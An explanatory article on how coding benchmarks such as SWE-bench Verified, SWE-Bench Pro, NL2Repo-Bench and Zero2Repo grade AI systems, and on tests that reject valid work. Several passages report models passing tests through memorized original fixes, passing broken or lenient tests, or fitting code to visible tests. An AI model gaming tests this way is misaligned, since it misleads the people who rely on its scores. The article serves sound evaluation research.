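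They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of one implementation, as in the pylint case. In 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the description didn't mention, as in the SymPy case. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems. OpenAI's summary attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct work, but the breakdown clearly supports that only for the first two groups, which add up to 54.3%.

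The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI chose, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose them because a strong model had trouble with them, and tests that reject valid fixes are one cause of such trouble. If none of the other 362 tasks had a flaw, the rate for all 500 would be 16.4%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since a model can pass an unfair test by happening to make the same choice as the developers.

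Aggarwal and Hu estimated the share of tasks in the whole benchmark whose tests are too strict. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and counted a task as too strict only if both models answered no. On tasks that human reviewers had already sorted, this method caught 89% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 23%, and correcting for both error rates changes that figure by less than one percentage point. The sorted tasks were clear cases, so the method may do worse on borderline ones.

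Wang and colleagues report a lower figure in *PAIChecker*, 13.6%, because they looked for mismatches between issue and pull request, some of which have nothing to do with strict tests. They put only one task in their category for tests that demand exact text missing from the issue. Aggarwal and Hu would count any test that accepts only one of several valid choices, even if most developers would make that choice.

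### Loosening the tests

An expert can judge a test too strict without showing that it has rejected a correct patch, so Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best public submissions to Verified. All were for flagged tasks and had failed only the tests for the fix itself. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then loosened the tests where the task description left a detail open. The researchers kept a loosened test only if the unrepaired code still failed it and the original fix and the previously passing patches still passed it.

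With the loosened tests, 61% of the failed patches passed. If all the patches that passed were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 solved tasks out of 500, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

That is an upper limit, because a looser test lets through more bad patches. In one pylint task, the issue asks the program to keep its data in a standard location, under `~/.local/share/`. The original test requires the cache folder instead, and none of the 30 submissions passed it. The loosened test accepts nearly any folder with pylint in its path, so it would wrongly accept `/tmp/pylint`. To see how much looseness alone contributes, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the previously failed patches passed. Most of these passes came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the passing patches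 they inspected were incomplete. Strict tests probably account for a good part of the 61%, but the experiment can't show the exact share.

Stricter tests can instead reject correct patches. SWE-ABS used the original fixes to generate additional tests for Verified, with the aim of catching bad patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS developers had to revise or remove the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied to the particular behavior of the original fix.

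### Models that remember the original

A model can also pass an over-strict test by remembering the original fix. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and decided to implement it because hidden tests would check the new behavior.

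Someone who has never seen Django 4.1 could solve the stated problem but would have little reason to choose that name. A model that has read the release notes could recall it. The test then measures knowledge of what the developers eventually did more than skill at fixing the problem. A model could have that knowledge without having seen the benchmark, since Django's documentation is public and useful training material.

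The effect on scores can be large. Suppose two models write valid fixes for all 500 tasks. One has not memorized any of the originals and fails all 82 tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed, while the other has memorized the necessary details for 41 of them. The second model scores 8.2 points higher, although the two are equally good at fixing bugs.

OpenAI also checked whether models from different companies had memorized the benchmark. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview needed only a task's identifier to produce a new validation pattern and the line numbers of the change. The models had therefore seen some of the material, but the check didn't measure how many of their passes depended on it. Still, OpenAI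 stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks from 11 repositories in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. Its tasks are longer, and people wrote a list of requirements and interfaces for each one, which should prevent cases like `get_annotation`.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit of 100 random tasks, appeared the day after OpenAI's recommendation. Its author, who used Claude for the analysis, most often found tests that barely checked the requested function. One task had a test that only a wrong answer can pass. The program flipt had an "is not one of" operator that mistakenly worked like "is one of". The developers later fixed it, but the benchmark had copied the earlier test, so a system that implements the operator correctly fails.

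OpenAI ran its own audit in July, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each of these, and a researcher made the final judgment, marking 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 and marked 249 as broken (34.1% of the benchmark). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June.

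"Broken" here covers overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that let incomplete work pass, so the 30% is not a rate of false rejection. The engineers considered lenient tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed over, so both may have missed some broken ones.

The best models had meanwhile reached 80.3% on the same tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the total. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memorization may explain others. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI released no task-by-task labels for either audit, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which explanation applies.

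Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later reviewed all 731 of the benchmark's tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and repaired or removed 480. In 141 of them, the main fault was a test that depended on behavior, names or files that the instructions never state. One of these tasks involves a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions led systems to report `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample` because the original code strips the ending. No system had solved the task before Dan and colleagues added that detail to the instructions. Afterwards, all five systems they tried solved it. This is stronger evidence of the fault than a reviewer's judgment, because the tests stayed the same and only the instructions changed.

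The estimates differ mainly because the reviewers counted different things:

| Review | Tasks covered | What the reviewers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 hard tasks from Verified | flawed tests or descriptions | 59.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | all 500 in Verified | pull request does not match the issue | 13.6% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | all 500 in Verified | tests reject some reasonable fix | 23% |
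| Aggarwal and Hu | all 731 in Pro | tests reject some reasonable fix | 35% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | all 731 in Pro, 286 in detail | broken in either direction | 27.4% (agents), 34.1% (engineers) |
| Dan and colleagues | all 731 in Pro | main fault is an unstated requirement | 19% |

### From an existing project to an empty folder

All these reviews concern changes to existing code, and none measured what happens when a system writes a whole project. In a repair task, most of the names the tests use already exist. The pylint patches started from a repository that contained `pylint/pyreverse/utils.py`, and they failed because one function was missing from that file.

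If the task were to write pylint from a description, a system would have to guess the names of the package, the folder, the file and the three functions in the same import line. With the illustrative 80% chance per name used earlier, it would get all six right about 26% of the time, compared with 80% if it had to guess only `get_annotation`. So false rejections should be more common in project-level code generation, unless the requirements supply the names, as some benchmarks' requirements do. This is an inference from how the tests work, but it agrees with what Zeng and colleagues found about the original tests of their Python packages.

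Some differences make unguessable names less of a problem for whole projects than in SWE-bench. The tests in a pull request concentrate on whatever the developers just changed, which is often something no user has heard of yet. A mature package's full test suite also covers its long-standing public functions, whose names appear in the documentation and may well appear in the requirements. Project-level benchmarks also often report a test pass rate, so a solution that misses one unguessable name may lose only part of its score, whereas in SWE-bench it fails the whole task.

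A system rebuilding a popular package may remember its file layout and function names from training, and would then pass tests that a valid but independently designed program fails. With an obscure package, it would have to guess the layout and names. Its pass rate could therefore be much lower on the obscure package even if the two programs were equally good.

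## Fixing the interface in the specification

The most direct way to prevent these false rejections is to put the names into the requirements. Dan and colleagues added one detail to the instructions of an unsolved SWE-Bench Pro task, and all five systems they tried could then solve it. Builders of a project-level benchmark can do this in advance by describing every package, function, command and error that the tests use.

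The interface description has to be close to complete. Tests for a real library may use hundreds of names. If they use 200 and the description covers 196, a system that guesses each of the other four correctly with probability 0.8, as in the earlier illustration, gets all four right only 41% of the time.

Each name given in the document also leaves the system one fewer decision to make. Some benchmarks prescribe only what a user of the program would type, while others also supply the file structure and every internal function.

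### From code skeletons to an empty folder

DevBench (2024) divides software development into stages and scores each one separately, with executable checks and a model judge. It covers 22 repositories in Python, Java, JavaScript and C/C++. A system that writes the code receives the requirements along with design documents that already specify how to divide the program.

Commit0, from the same year, gives the system more information. For each of its 54 Python libraries, the system receives a specification and a code skeleton with the files and function signatures (each function's name and arguments) in place but the function bodies missing. The system can also run the tests that determine its score, as Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) point out in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding*. False rejections are very unlikely, because the names are already in the files and the system can learn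 any other required detail from a failing test. But the system never has to judge whether the program is finished, which is why Lyu and colleagues left Commit0 out of their experiments. It could also fit its code to the tests and neglect whatever they don't cover.

Larger collections still use this approach. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) introduces LEGO-REPO, in which systems rebuild 522 Python packages from their public interfaces and original tests. The paper states that the benchmark is about making the parts of a repository work together and does not cover unconstrained design.

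NL2Repo-Bench and Zero2Repo both start from an empty folder and hide the tests, but they prescribe different amounts of the design:

| Benchmark | What the system receives | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 (2024) | specification, code skeleton, test results | function bodies |
| DevBench (2024) | requirements and, for writing code, design documents | the work of one stage |
| NL2Repo-Bench (2025) | file layout, and the name, arguments and behavior of every function | all the code, inside a known structure |
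| Zero2Repo (2026) | required behavior, public names, commands and error types | files, internal functions, algorithms |

### A document that lists every function

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses 104 Python libraries from GitHub. Each has between 300 and 120,000 lines of code, at least 10 GitHub stars, and a test suite that the original code passes. The original tests are used unchanged to grade new implementations, so the document that describes each library must cover everything its tests use or check.

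To specify the interface, an annotator first runs a program that parses the source code into syntax trees and lists every class, function and constant with its name, signature and file. The annotator then describes each entry's purpose, inputs, outputs and behavior. The described behavior must match the code exactly. A language model may draft the text, but the annotator must check every detail against the source.

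The rest of the document contains a summary of the project, the third-party packages it needs, examples for some important functions, and the full directory layout except for the test folder. The documents average about 18,800 tokens. Ding and colleagues put the generated code at 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, so the description can be longer than the program.

Python experts then compare the document with the code, and a second scan confirms that the document contains every core function with the right signature. Ding and colleagues also remove obstacles unrelated to how the software works. For example, if the original build script requires a readme file, they delete that requirement or supply a dummy file.

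A scan can confirm that a function appears in the document, but not that the description covers the behavior a test checks. So Ding and colleagues also run strong coding agents on every task, giving them only the document. A senior engineer reads all the failed tests and error messages and decides whether the agent, the document or the test environment is at fault. The team then corrects the task and repeats the checks.

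Ding and colleagues conclude that the remaining failures are all due to the models, which is too strong. The engineer sees only the faults that make a trial agent fail. An agent that remembers the original library may supply a missing detail from memory and pass. Another agent's package may fail to import and never reach the test with the unfair requirement.

Of the three developers who failed the Django to-do list's test for deleting an item, the first would have known from a document of this kind that the class `Item` belongs in `models.py`, and the second that the helper is called `remove_item`. The third, who erased the database row instead of recording a deletion date in it, would have passed only if the description of `remove_item` included the `deleted_at` column. The method depends on annotators to notice such details, and a function can have many of them.

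### Scores in 2025 and since

In results that Ding and colleagues published in December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Claude Code agent had the highest average pass rate, at 40.2% of the tests. Gemini 3 Pro passed 34.2% and GPT-5 passed 21.7%. GPT-5 often stopped partway to ask a user for guidance and received none, and it ended 84.5% of its tasks without declaring them finished. No system passed all the tests for more than five of the 104 libraries.

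To see how much the hidden tests matter, Ding and colleagues ran the leading system again with all the tests visible:

| Size of the original library | Tests passed, document only | Tests passed, document and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,500 lines | 51.8% | 73.2% |
| 1,500 to 4,000 lines | 44.5% | 67.5% |
| Over 4,000 lines | 25.1% | 35.6% |
| All 104 libraries | 40.2% | 59.4% |

The number of libraries that passed completely rose from 3 to 18. A system that can read the tests will find any required name or detail that the document omits, so omissions probably explain at most about 19 points of the original shortfall. The true share is likely smaller, since visible tests also help a system find its own bugs. About 40% of the tests still failed when the system could read them, and hidden names are unlikely to have caused those failures.

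The scores have since risen, even for small models. In the *CodeTeam* experiments of June 2026, the open model Qwen3.8-27B passed 33% of the tests with the weakest workflow. The best open model in December, DeepSeek-V3.2, had passed 27.6%. The strongest models of late 2026 are much stronger than Qwen3.8-27B, so they probably score higher.

The newer results also weaken the December conclusion that the benchmark mostly measures the underlying model. Ding and colleagues inferred this because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored within about one point of the same figure in three agent programs. But in *CodeTeam*, the choice of workflow alone changed one model's score by up to 15 points.

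### What the original tests force into the document

Researchers disagree about how much freedom NL2Repo-Bench leaves the system being tested. Ding and colleagues say it provides no scaffolding or signatures and leaves the system to design the architecture. In *CodeTeam*, Wang and colleagues also class this kind of task as entirely unconstrained. But *Repo0* (2026) counts NL2Repo-Bench among the benchmarks that supply the original architecture and a detailed organization of its modules.

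The instructions to the annotators support *Repo0* on this point. Annotators must specify all the files of the original implementation so that a model can reconstruct the same structure. They must also give the signature of every function. The system starts without code but with a detailed plan of the code it should write.

Ding and colleagues could hardly have left these details out, because the original tests depend on them. Giving the system more freedom would require rewriting the tests.

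### Contracts and rewritten tests

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) fixes the interface in the specification. It has 17 tasks drawn from open-source projects: nine in Python, two each in TypeScript, Go and C, and one each in C++ and Zig. Each system receives two documents. The requirements document describes what the software must do, including how it handles boundary cases and failures. The *interface contract* fixes the names of the package and its public functions and commands, the form of the arguments and results, and the types of error. The system chooses everything else.

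Language models write both documents from the project's code, documentation and tests. They also rewrite the tests to use only what the contract contains, so that no test depends on a private helper, the file layout or an undocumented choice. Expected results come from sources such as fixed examples or Python's standard library. For example, a test of digital signatures computes the correct signature separately and compares it with the program's output. Before releasing a task, Yang, Shi and colleagues check that an adapted version of the original project passes the tests and that deliberately faulty programs fail them.

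The to-do list's deletion test would also change. It would delete an item through a public function and check that the item no longer appears in the list. All three developers who failed the original test would pass if they used the public names in the contract.

Tomlparse, one of the 17 tasks, shows how specific a contract has to be. The task is to write a Python library that reads TOML, a format for configuration files. Python normally stores `0.1` as a binary number very slightly different from 0.1, but a program that needs the exact value can use Python's `Decimal` type instead. The library must therefore let its caller supply a function to convert numbers like 0.1, and must not apply that function to integers.

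The contract gives the public function as `loads(s, *, parse_float=float)`. The argument `s` is the TOML text, and `parse_float` is the function that converts floats, by default Python's `float`. The star means that the caller must pass `parse_float` by name. One test passes `Decimal` as the converter and reads 0.1. If the library gives the converter the original characters, the result is exactly `Decimal("0.1")`. If it first turns them into a binary number and converts that, the result begins 0.10000000000000000555, and the test fails. Another test reads the lines `a = 1` and `b = 1.0`, and requires `a` to remain an integer and `b` to become a `Decimal`.

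A library can find the numbers with a regular expression or by reading the text one character at a time, and either version can pass the tests. But if the specification didn't fix the interface, a correct library might name the `parse_float` option `float_type`, and every test that used `parse_float` would fail.

The contract also includes a much odder rule. If the converter returns a list or a dictionary, `loads` must raise a `ValueError`, but not the library's own `TOMLDecodeError`, which is a subclass of `ValueError`. Few developers would guess this rule from a general description of the feature, and a library with a different rule could be just as useful. A test can fairly enforce the rule because it is in the contract, but including it there turns a detail of one existing library into a requirement for every other.

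### Results on Zero2Repo

Yang, Shi and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and an agent program on 17 tasks. A task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex solved 15, and Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode solved 14. With a different agent program, the same models solved 12 and 11 respectively. Two models solved only one task each. Each combination had a single attempt per task, so some of these differences may be chance.

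Every task except one, a C library of navigation filters, was solved by at least one combination. This is good evidence that the rewritten tests accept programs other than the original, because the systems wrote theirs without seeing the tests or the source code. For the unsolved task, the scores can't show whether the systems made mistakes or a test requires something the documents leave out.

Some systems may have known the originals from training. Yang, Shi and colleagues chose well-known projects for the first 11 tasks and replaced identifying names. The command-line toolkit Click, for example, became Optlyn. They acknowledge that a model may still recognize a project and recall its code. Across all 18 combinations, the systems succeeded in 51% of attempts at these 11 tasks and 31% at the other six. GPT-6 Astra in Codex, however, solved 10 of the 11 and five of the six, so the best result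 doesn't seem to depend much on famous projects. The two groups also differ in language and difficulty, and six tasks are too few to separate these differences from the effect of recalling code.

Scores on NL2Repo-Bench and Zero2Repo aren't directly comparable either. Zero2Repo's top system solved 88% of its tasks completely, while the best system of December 2025 managed about 5% on NL2Repo-Bench. The models tested on Zero2Repo are almost a year newer, the projects are different, and the tests no longer depend on private functions. Nobody has run the same models on the same projects with both kinds of tests, which would show how much of the difference comes from rewriting the tests.

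### Describing a library of 74,000 lines

Listing every function becomes harder as projects grow. The median library in NL2Repo-Bench has between 1,500 and 4,000 lines, and the benchmark's documents average 18,800 tokens. At the same ratio, a document for a library of 74,000 lines would have very roughly 350,000 to 900,000 tokens. Even a model that can take in that much text would have to find the relevant parts repeatedly while it works.

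*NL2Repo-Pro* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) works at this size. It has 150 tasks from real libraries, in five programming languages and 14 types of project. The median library has 74,000 lines, more than eight times the median in ProgramBench. An overview document arranges each library's features in dependency layers, and every feature has its own specification. In a to-do application, storing items would be in the lowest layer, adding and completing them in the next, and filtering for open items above those. A system can build one layer at a time and read only the specifications it needs, much as a team would. The system has no network access and cannot see the original repository.

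Projects this large are also harder to score. Qi and colleagues argue that an all-or-nothing verdict doesn't show how much of a large library works, while a test pass rate can overstate it. Suppose the to-do application has 90 tests for storing items and 10 for everything else. A program that stores items correctly and does nothing else would pass 90% of the tests, but its user couldn't tick an item off.

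### Is it still a test of design?

Zeng and colleagues, whose benchmark E2EDevBench has 50 PyPI projects, object that benchmarks with fixed interfaces measure how well a system fills in a finished design and leave out the work of designing a program from its requirements. Ding and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier benchmarks, saying that predefined signatures turn the task into "constrained code infilling". The complaint also applies to their own benchmark, NL2Repo-Bench, because its documents contain the signature of every function.

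Lyu and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of agents on ProgramBench, where the system has to choose its own code structure. On three hard tasks with a budget of up to 20 hours, the team usually divided its code into more files. The team did clearly better at equal cost on the task where the single agent put nearly everything into one file. Where the single agent also wrote separate modules, the gap was small or the single agent did better. Three tasks can't establish that the structure caused the difference, but they suggest that a benchmark with a prescribed layout leaves out a decision that affects the result.

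A detailed list of functions also makes the requirements easier to understand. A system given only "the library must parse TOML" might not support exact decimals, but the argument `parse_float` would reveal that option. Working out which features vague requirements imply is part of a developer's job, and the list removes much of that work.

The usual reply is that real projects have fixed interfaces too. A developer who replaces a library in an existing product must keep its function names. Two teams that build the two halves of a web service agree on addresses and data formats before they start. Lyu and colleagues consider it typical of real development to work from a written specification, without a finished program to copy. When the interface is fixed in advance, a program that uses other names is wrong, and tests should reject it.

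This reply is a good defense of Zero2Repo's contracts, which mostly cover what a library's users would type. It is a weaker defense of NL2Repo-Bench, which also specifies private functions and the file each one belongs in, because customers seldom have a reason to dictate those details. Zero2Repo's contracts are still tidier than most real ones, since language models wrote them with a working program to consult. A high score shows that a system can build a library from a precise description, but it is much weaker evidence that the system could have written that description from a customer's request.

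Contracts suit libraries and command-line tools best because their users type the names that the tests need. In a graphical application, the details that matter to users are harder to separate from those that matter only to the tests. Someone who wants a to-do list would rarely ask for the fixed URLs and counter wording in TodoMVC's specification. A contract could also prescribe the markup that browser tests rely on, but that would leave the system fewer design decisions to make.

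## Testing the finished program from outside, as a user would

People who use a to-do list open the page, look for a way to add an item, and try it, without reading a contract first. A test can work the same way if it uses only what a user would, such as a page in a browser, a command line or an output file. To check deletion, it would open the list, delete "buy milk", reload the page and see whether the item is gone. This test would pass all three versions that failed the original developer's test.

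Differences between the implementations' interfaces still matter, because a person can find the page that shows the list and the control that deletes an item by looking, but an ordinary test script needs the page's exact address and the control's exact name.

Many web applications have a server that other programs can call directly. Testing the server is easier than operating a browser, but it can miss failures that users would encounter. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, includes building a clone of the chat program Slack. One solution passed all the server checks, but a browser test showed that users could not get past the registration window. For the Slack clone and two similar tasks, a solution now has to pass both kinds of test.

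### ProjectEval's scripts

ProjectEval, a benchmark of websites and console programs by Liu and colleagues, was the fullest early attempt to test whole projects in this way. It has 20 tasks and 284 tests. Each task has about 14 tests, including one that only checks that the program runs. Seven tasks come from two older benchmarks, SoftwareDev and ProjectDev. SoftwareDev had no tests, and ProjectDev relied on people working through a checklist.

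Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write the tests from each project's checklist of features, and human reviewers corrected them. The tests are not allowed to use the testing tools of the technology the project is built with. Most website tests use Selenium, a library that lets a script open pages, type, click and read what appears. Tests for console programs use Python's `subprocess` module to start the program, send it keyboard input and collect what it prints.

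The same tests apply whether the system received a sentence or two, the checklist, or the skeleton. A system that sees only the short prompt can build exactly what it describes and still fail a test for a feature on the checklist. The reviewers' instructions also ask for tests of common-sense requirements that the checklist may not mention, such as checking that the user has logged in. These gaps probably had little effect on scores at the time. GPT-4o passed 16.06% of the tests with the short prompt and 15.42% with the checklist, so knowing the full list of features didn't help it. A stronger system would be more likely to lose points this way.

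### Asking the system where things are

Liu and colleagues handle visible variation by having the system that wrote the program fill in the details the tests need. They compare these details to a user manual that a developer gives to users. The procedure has five steps:

1. Each test leaves blanks for the details that differ between programs, such as a page address. A language model reads the test and writes a *parameter description*, which explains in plain English what belongs in each blank.
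2. The system under test receives the task and writes its program, without seeing the tests or the parameter descriptions.
3. The system then receives its own code together with the parameter descriptions, and answers each one.
4. The grader inserts the answers into the tests.
5. The grader starts the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and runs the tests.

In Liu and colleagues' own example, a parameter called `test_url` stands for the address of the page that shows all the tasks. The other names in the following sketch of a test are invented:

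```
open the page at test_url
type "buy milk" into title_field
click add_button
check that "buy milk" appears in list_area
open the page at open_url
check that "buy milk" appears there too
```

The developers of the Django and plain JavaScript versions would fill it in differently:

| What the test needs to know | Django version | Plain JavaScript version |
|---|---|---|
| `test_url`, the page that shows all the tasks | `/tasks/` | `/` |
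| `title_field`, the field for a new item | `id_title` | `new-item` |
| `add_button`, the button that adds it | `save-task` | `plus` |
| `list_area`, the part of the page with the items | `task-list` | `items` |
| `open_url`, the page that shows only open items | `/tasks/open/` | `/?show=open` |

With these answers, one test works on both programs. One button says "Save task" and the other "+", but the script finds each by its identifier in the page's markup.

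Looking up a name in one's own code is much easier than guessing one that someone else chose. In the earlier illustration, a system that had to guess ten names got them all right only 11% of the time. If it reads the names from its own code instead and gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time.

ProjectEval restricts implementations more than this method requires. Its prompt names the technology to use, mainly Django for websites, so a React version would break the instructions. The prompt also recommends giving every page element an identifier, which makes the questions easier to answer. Liu and colleagues point out that the tests themselves could check a program in any language.

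### How a working program can still fail

The score depends on the answers as well as on the program. If the Django developer's system gives `/tasks/open` as the page that lists all the items, the test adds "buy milk", looks for it on the wrong page, and fails even though the application works.

GPT-4o made mistakes of this kind. Liu and colleagues sent it the log of one of its projects, a password generator, and asked it to explain its steps. It reported giving the identifier `title` where the test needed the identifier of the description on the "About" page, reusing the identifier of the length field for a test about lower-case letters, and assuming there was a "copy" button. A model's account of its own work is weak evidence of why it made a mistake, but anyone can compare the answers with the code.

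A wrong answer can also make a bad program pass. If the test for the "About" page only checks that the named element contains some text, the answer `title` passes even when the page has no description.

Some questions have no correct answer. Suppose a fourth developer adds a switch to the main page that hides the finished items without changing the address. This meets the requirement to show only open items, but the list of open items has no address of its own to put in `open_url`. The blanks allow for different names, but the test still fixes the order of the steps and the kind of control.

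Differences in behavior cause similar problems. Only the Django version shows an error message when a user submits an empty title, so a test that checks for one would fail the other two, whatever identifiers the system supplies. A test that checks only that no blank item appears would pass all three.

One wrong answer can also make many tests fail. Suppose a project has 14 tests. The first checks that the program runs, and the other 13 start from the page that shows the list. If the system gives the wrong address for that page, only the first test passes, and the score is 7%. A missing feature that those 13 tests depend on would produce the same score, so the score doesn't show whether the program or the answer was wrong.

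Chains of dependent tests are hard to avoid, because a test of deletion needs an item to delete. Vision2Web, a benchmark of websites built from pictures and requirements, uses them on purpose. *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (2026) describes how an agent operates each site in a single browser session, with each test starting from the state the previous one left. This checks whether the site keeps its data correctly over a longer visit. If an earlier failure blocks a test, the grader counts that test as failed.

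When a project has to produce a file, ProjectEval's tests still depend on the reference solution's file. If the to-do list exports its items to a spreadsheet, two developers might choose different names for the first column, such as "Task" and "Title", or put the dates in a different order. Both files are useful, but at most one matches the reference exactly. A test could instead check that every item appears in the file once, although it would still have to find the right column.

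### ProjectEval's results

GPT-4o scored highest in 2025, passing 19.72% of the tests in a single run from the short prompt. No other model passed more than 10% in a single run. GPT-4o inside the OpenHands agent passed only 7.39%, partly because it left eight of the 20 tasks unfinished.

Liu and colleagues didn't measure how many failures were false rejections. Most of the failures they describe were real, such as answers in an unusable format, missing essential files, and sections left blank. With so few working programs, false rejections probably made little difference. If current models took the same tests, wrong parameter answers and unstated features would probably account for a much larger share of failures.

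### Fixed input and output

A benchmark can remove most of the visible variation by specifying exactly what the program reads and prints. *ProjDevBench* does this with an online judge, the kind of website programming courses use to grade homework. The judge compiles each submission, runs it on hidden inputs and compares what it prints with the expected output.

To build *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with about 2,800 problems from one such site for computer science students. They kept about 100 that require a real project, with several files or a program that responds to a series of commands, and then chose 20 with clear specifications and thorough tests. The tasks include interpreters, management systems and storage components, and the human solutions average about ten source files. Some tasks provide part of the code, while others start from nothing.

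A to-do list specification for an online judge might define three commands: `add buy milk` adds an item, `done 1` marks the first item as done, and `open` prints the open items, one per line, with their numbers. The three developers could still organize their code in any way. Questions about addresses and buttons would no longer arise, but the specification would have to give the exact response to an empty title. If it requires `error: empty title`, a program that prints `title missing` is wrong.

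This makes grading reliable but limits what a benchmark can ask for. It rules out web pages, which can't be expressed as a few lines of text, and it rules out tasks with many acceptable outputs unless someone writes a special checker. Lu and colleagues also narrowed the range of tasks by keeping less than 1% of the problems they started with, partly because they wanted clear specifications. As a result, the tasks contain few of the gaps that make ordinary requirements hard to grade.

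Some requirements can't be checked from outside. For example, a task may forbid a particular library, but a program that uses it can print the same output as one that doesn't. A program can also exploit a weakness in the tests. For these reasons, 20% of the final score comes from a code review, done partly by a language model, and the other 80% comes from the judge.

The best combination, GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, averaged 76.73 out of 100 on the judge, and 69.22 on tasks that started from nothing. Across all combinations, the judge accepted only 27.38% of submissions. Of the failures, 42% were wrong answers and 14% exceeded time limits. The systems could submit between two and 18 times per problem, and the judge reported the kind of failure. They could therefore correct a misread format, which a system in ProjectEval cannot do.

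### Putting the visible names in the request

Fixed browser scripts can also work if they rely only on things the request mentions. *WebWorld* (2026) uses one such benchmark, HTMLBench-400, which has 400 prompts for single-file web pages and 6,000 browser tests. The tests click, type, hover, resize the window and check the result. They don't depend on a particular framework or on hidden assumptions about the source code.

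The wording of the request determines how much a script can check. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which websites grow through a series of requests, compares one of its own requests with a task from the older Web-Bench. In wording no ordinary customer would use, the Web-Bench task asks for a component named `BlogList` in the file `Main.tsx`, 300 pixels wide, with titles in elements of the class `list-item`. In the *EvoWeb* request, someone who wants to keep their best links on top asks for a pin on each link and for "Move Up" and "Move Down" buttons.

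The customer has a reason to name those buttons, and the test can use the name to find them. The request also specifies that an unpinned link should return to its old position, so the test has an expected result. The system still decides how to store the order and where on the page to put the buttons. A request that specifies too many such details starts to read like a contract. *The Agents on Rails Files* (Dementyev and Turner, 2026) uses the term "UI/UX contract" for agreements like these between a test and an application whose code the tester has never seen.

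Fixed checks can go wrong even when the program under test never changes. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined benchmarks in which an agent operates existing websites and desktop programs. Of 150 attempts marked as failures, 15.3% were marked wrongly. The evaluator had rejected a correct result in 10.7% of the 150, and the task itself was broken in 4.7%. These figures can't be applied to generated software, but there the checks have to work on a different program every time.

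### A browser agent in place of a script

A *browser agent* is a language model that repeatedly looks at a page and decides what to click or type. It can follow a plan written in ordinary English, such as "add an item called buy milk, mark it as done, reload the page, and check that it is still done". It would find "Save task" on the Django version and "+" on the plain version, without anyone supplying an address or an identifier. It can also handle the fourth developer's switch.

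*Vibe Code Bench* (2026) grades complete web applications this way. Vals AI, which built it, first tried automatically written unit tests and browser scripts, then replaced them with a browser agent that it compared with human testers. The benchmark has 100 application descriptions and 964 workflows (sequences of actions a user might take), which contain 10,131 small steps in total.

The agent's flexibility also makes it less reliable, because it can misread a page, click the wrong thing or give up too early. In the comparisons for *Vibe Code Bench*, two evaluators agreed on between 31.8% and 93.6% of the steps, depending on the pair. A score therefore depends on the evaluator as well as the system being tested, and if a benchmark changes its evaluator, its new scores can't be compared with the old ones.

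Scores have nevertheless risen far above ProjectEval's. As of November 11, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Vibe Code Bench ranking with 93.77%. According to Vals AI, no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test.

Replit, a company whose users build software by giving instructions to an agent, developed a similar benchmark with the investment firm Georgian. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which started from applications that Replit's users had already built. Georgian's *Vibe Check* explains that the team wrote the requirements in plain English, without technical constraints, and then wrote test plans for things a real user would do, such as clicking through a booking. According to *Partial Routing* (2026), Replit uses ViBench alongside experiments with real users to check changes to its product. If the benchmark often rejected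 good applications, its results would eventually conflict with those of the experiments.

### Why 98% of the plans can mean 65% of the products

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) extends the method to products that grow over time. It has 17 web products modeled on widely used software. A system builds each one through a series of feature requests, about 14 per product and 241 in all. A browser agent grades the products only at the end, using 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product. A build passes only if it passes every plan for its product.

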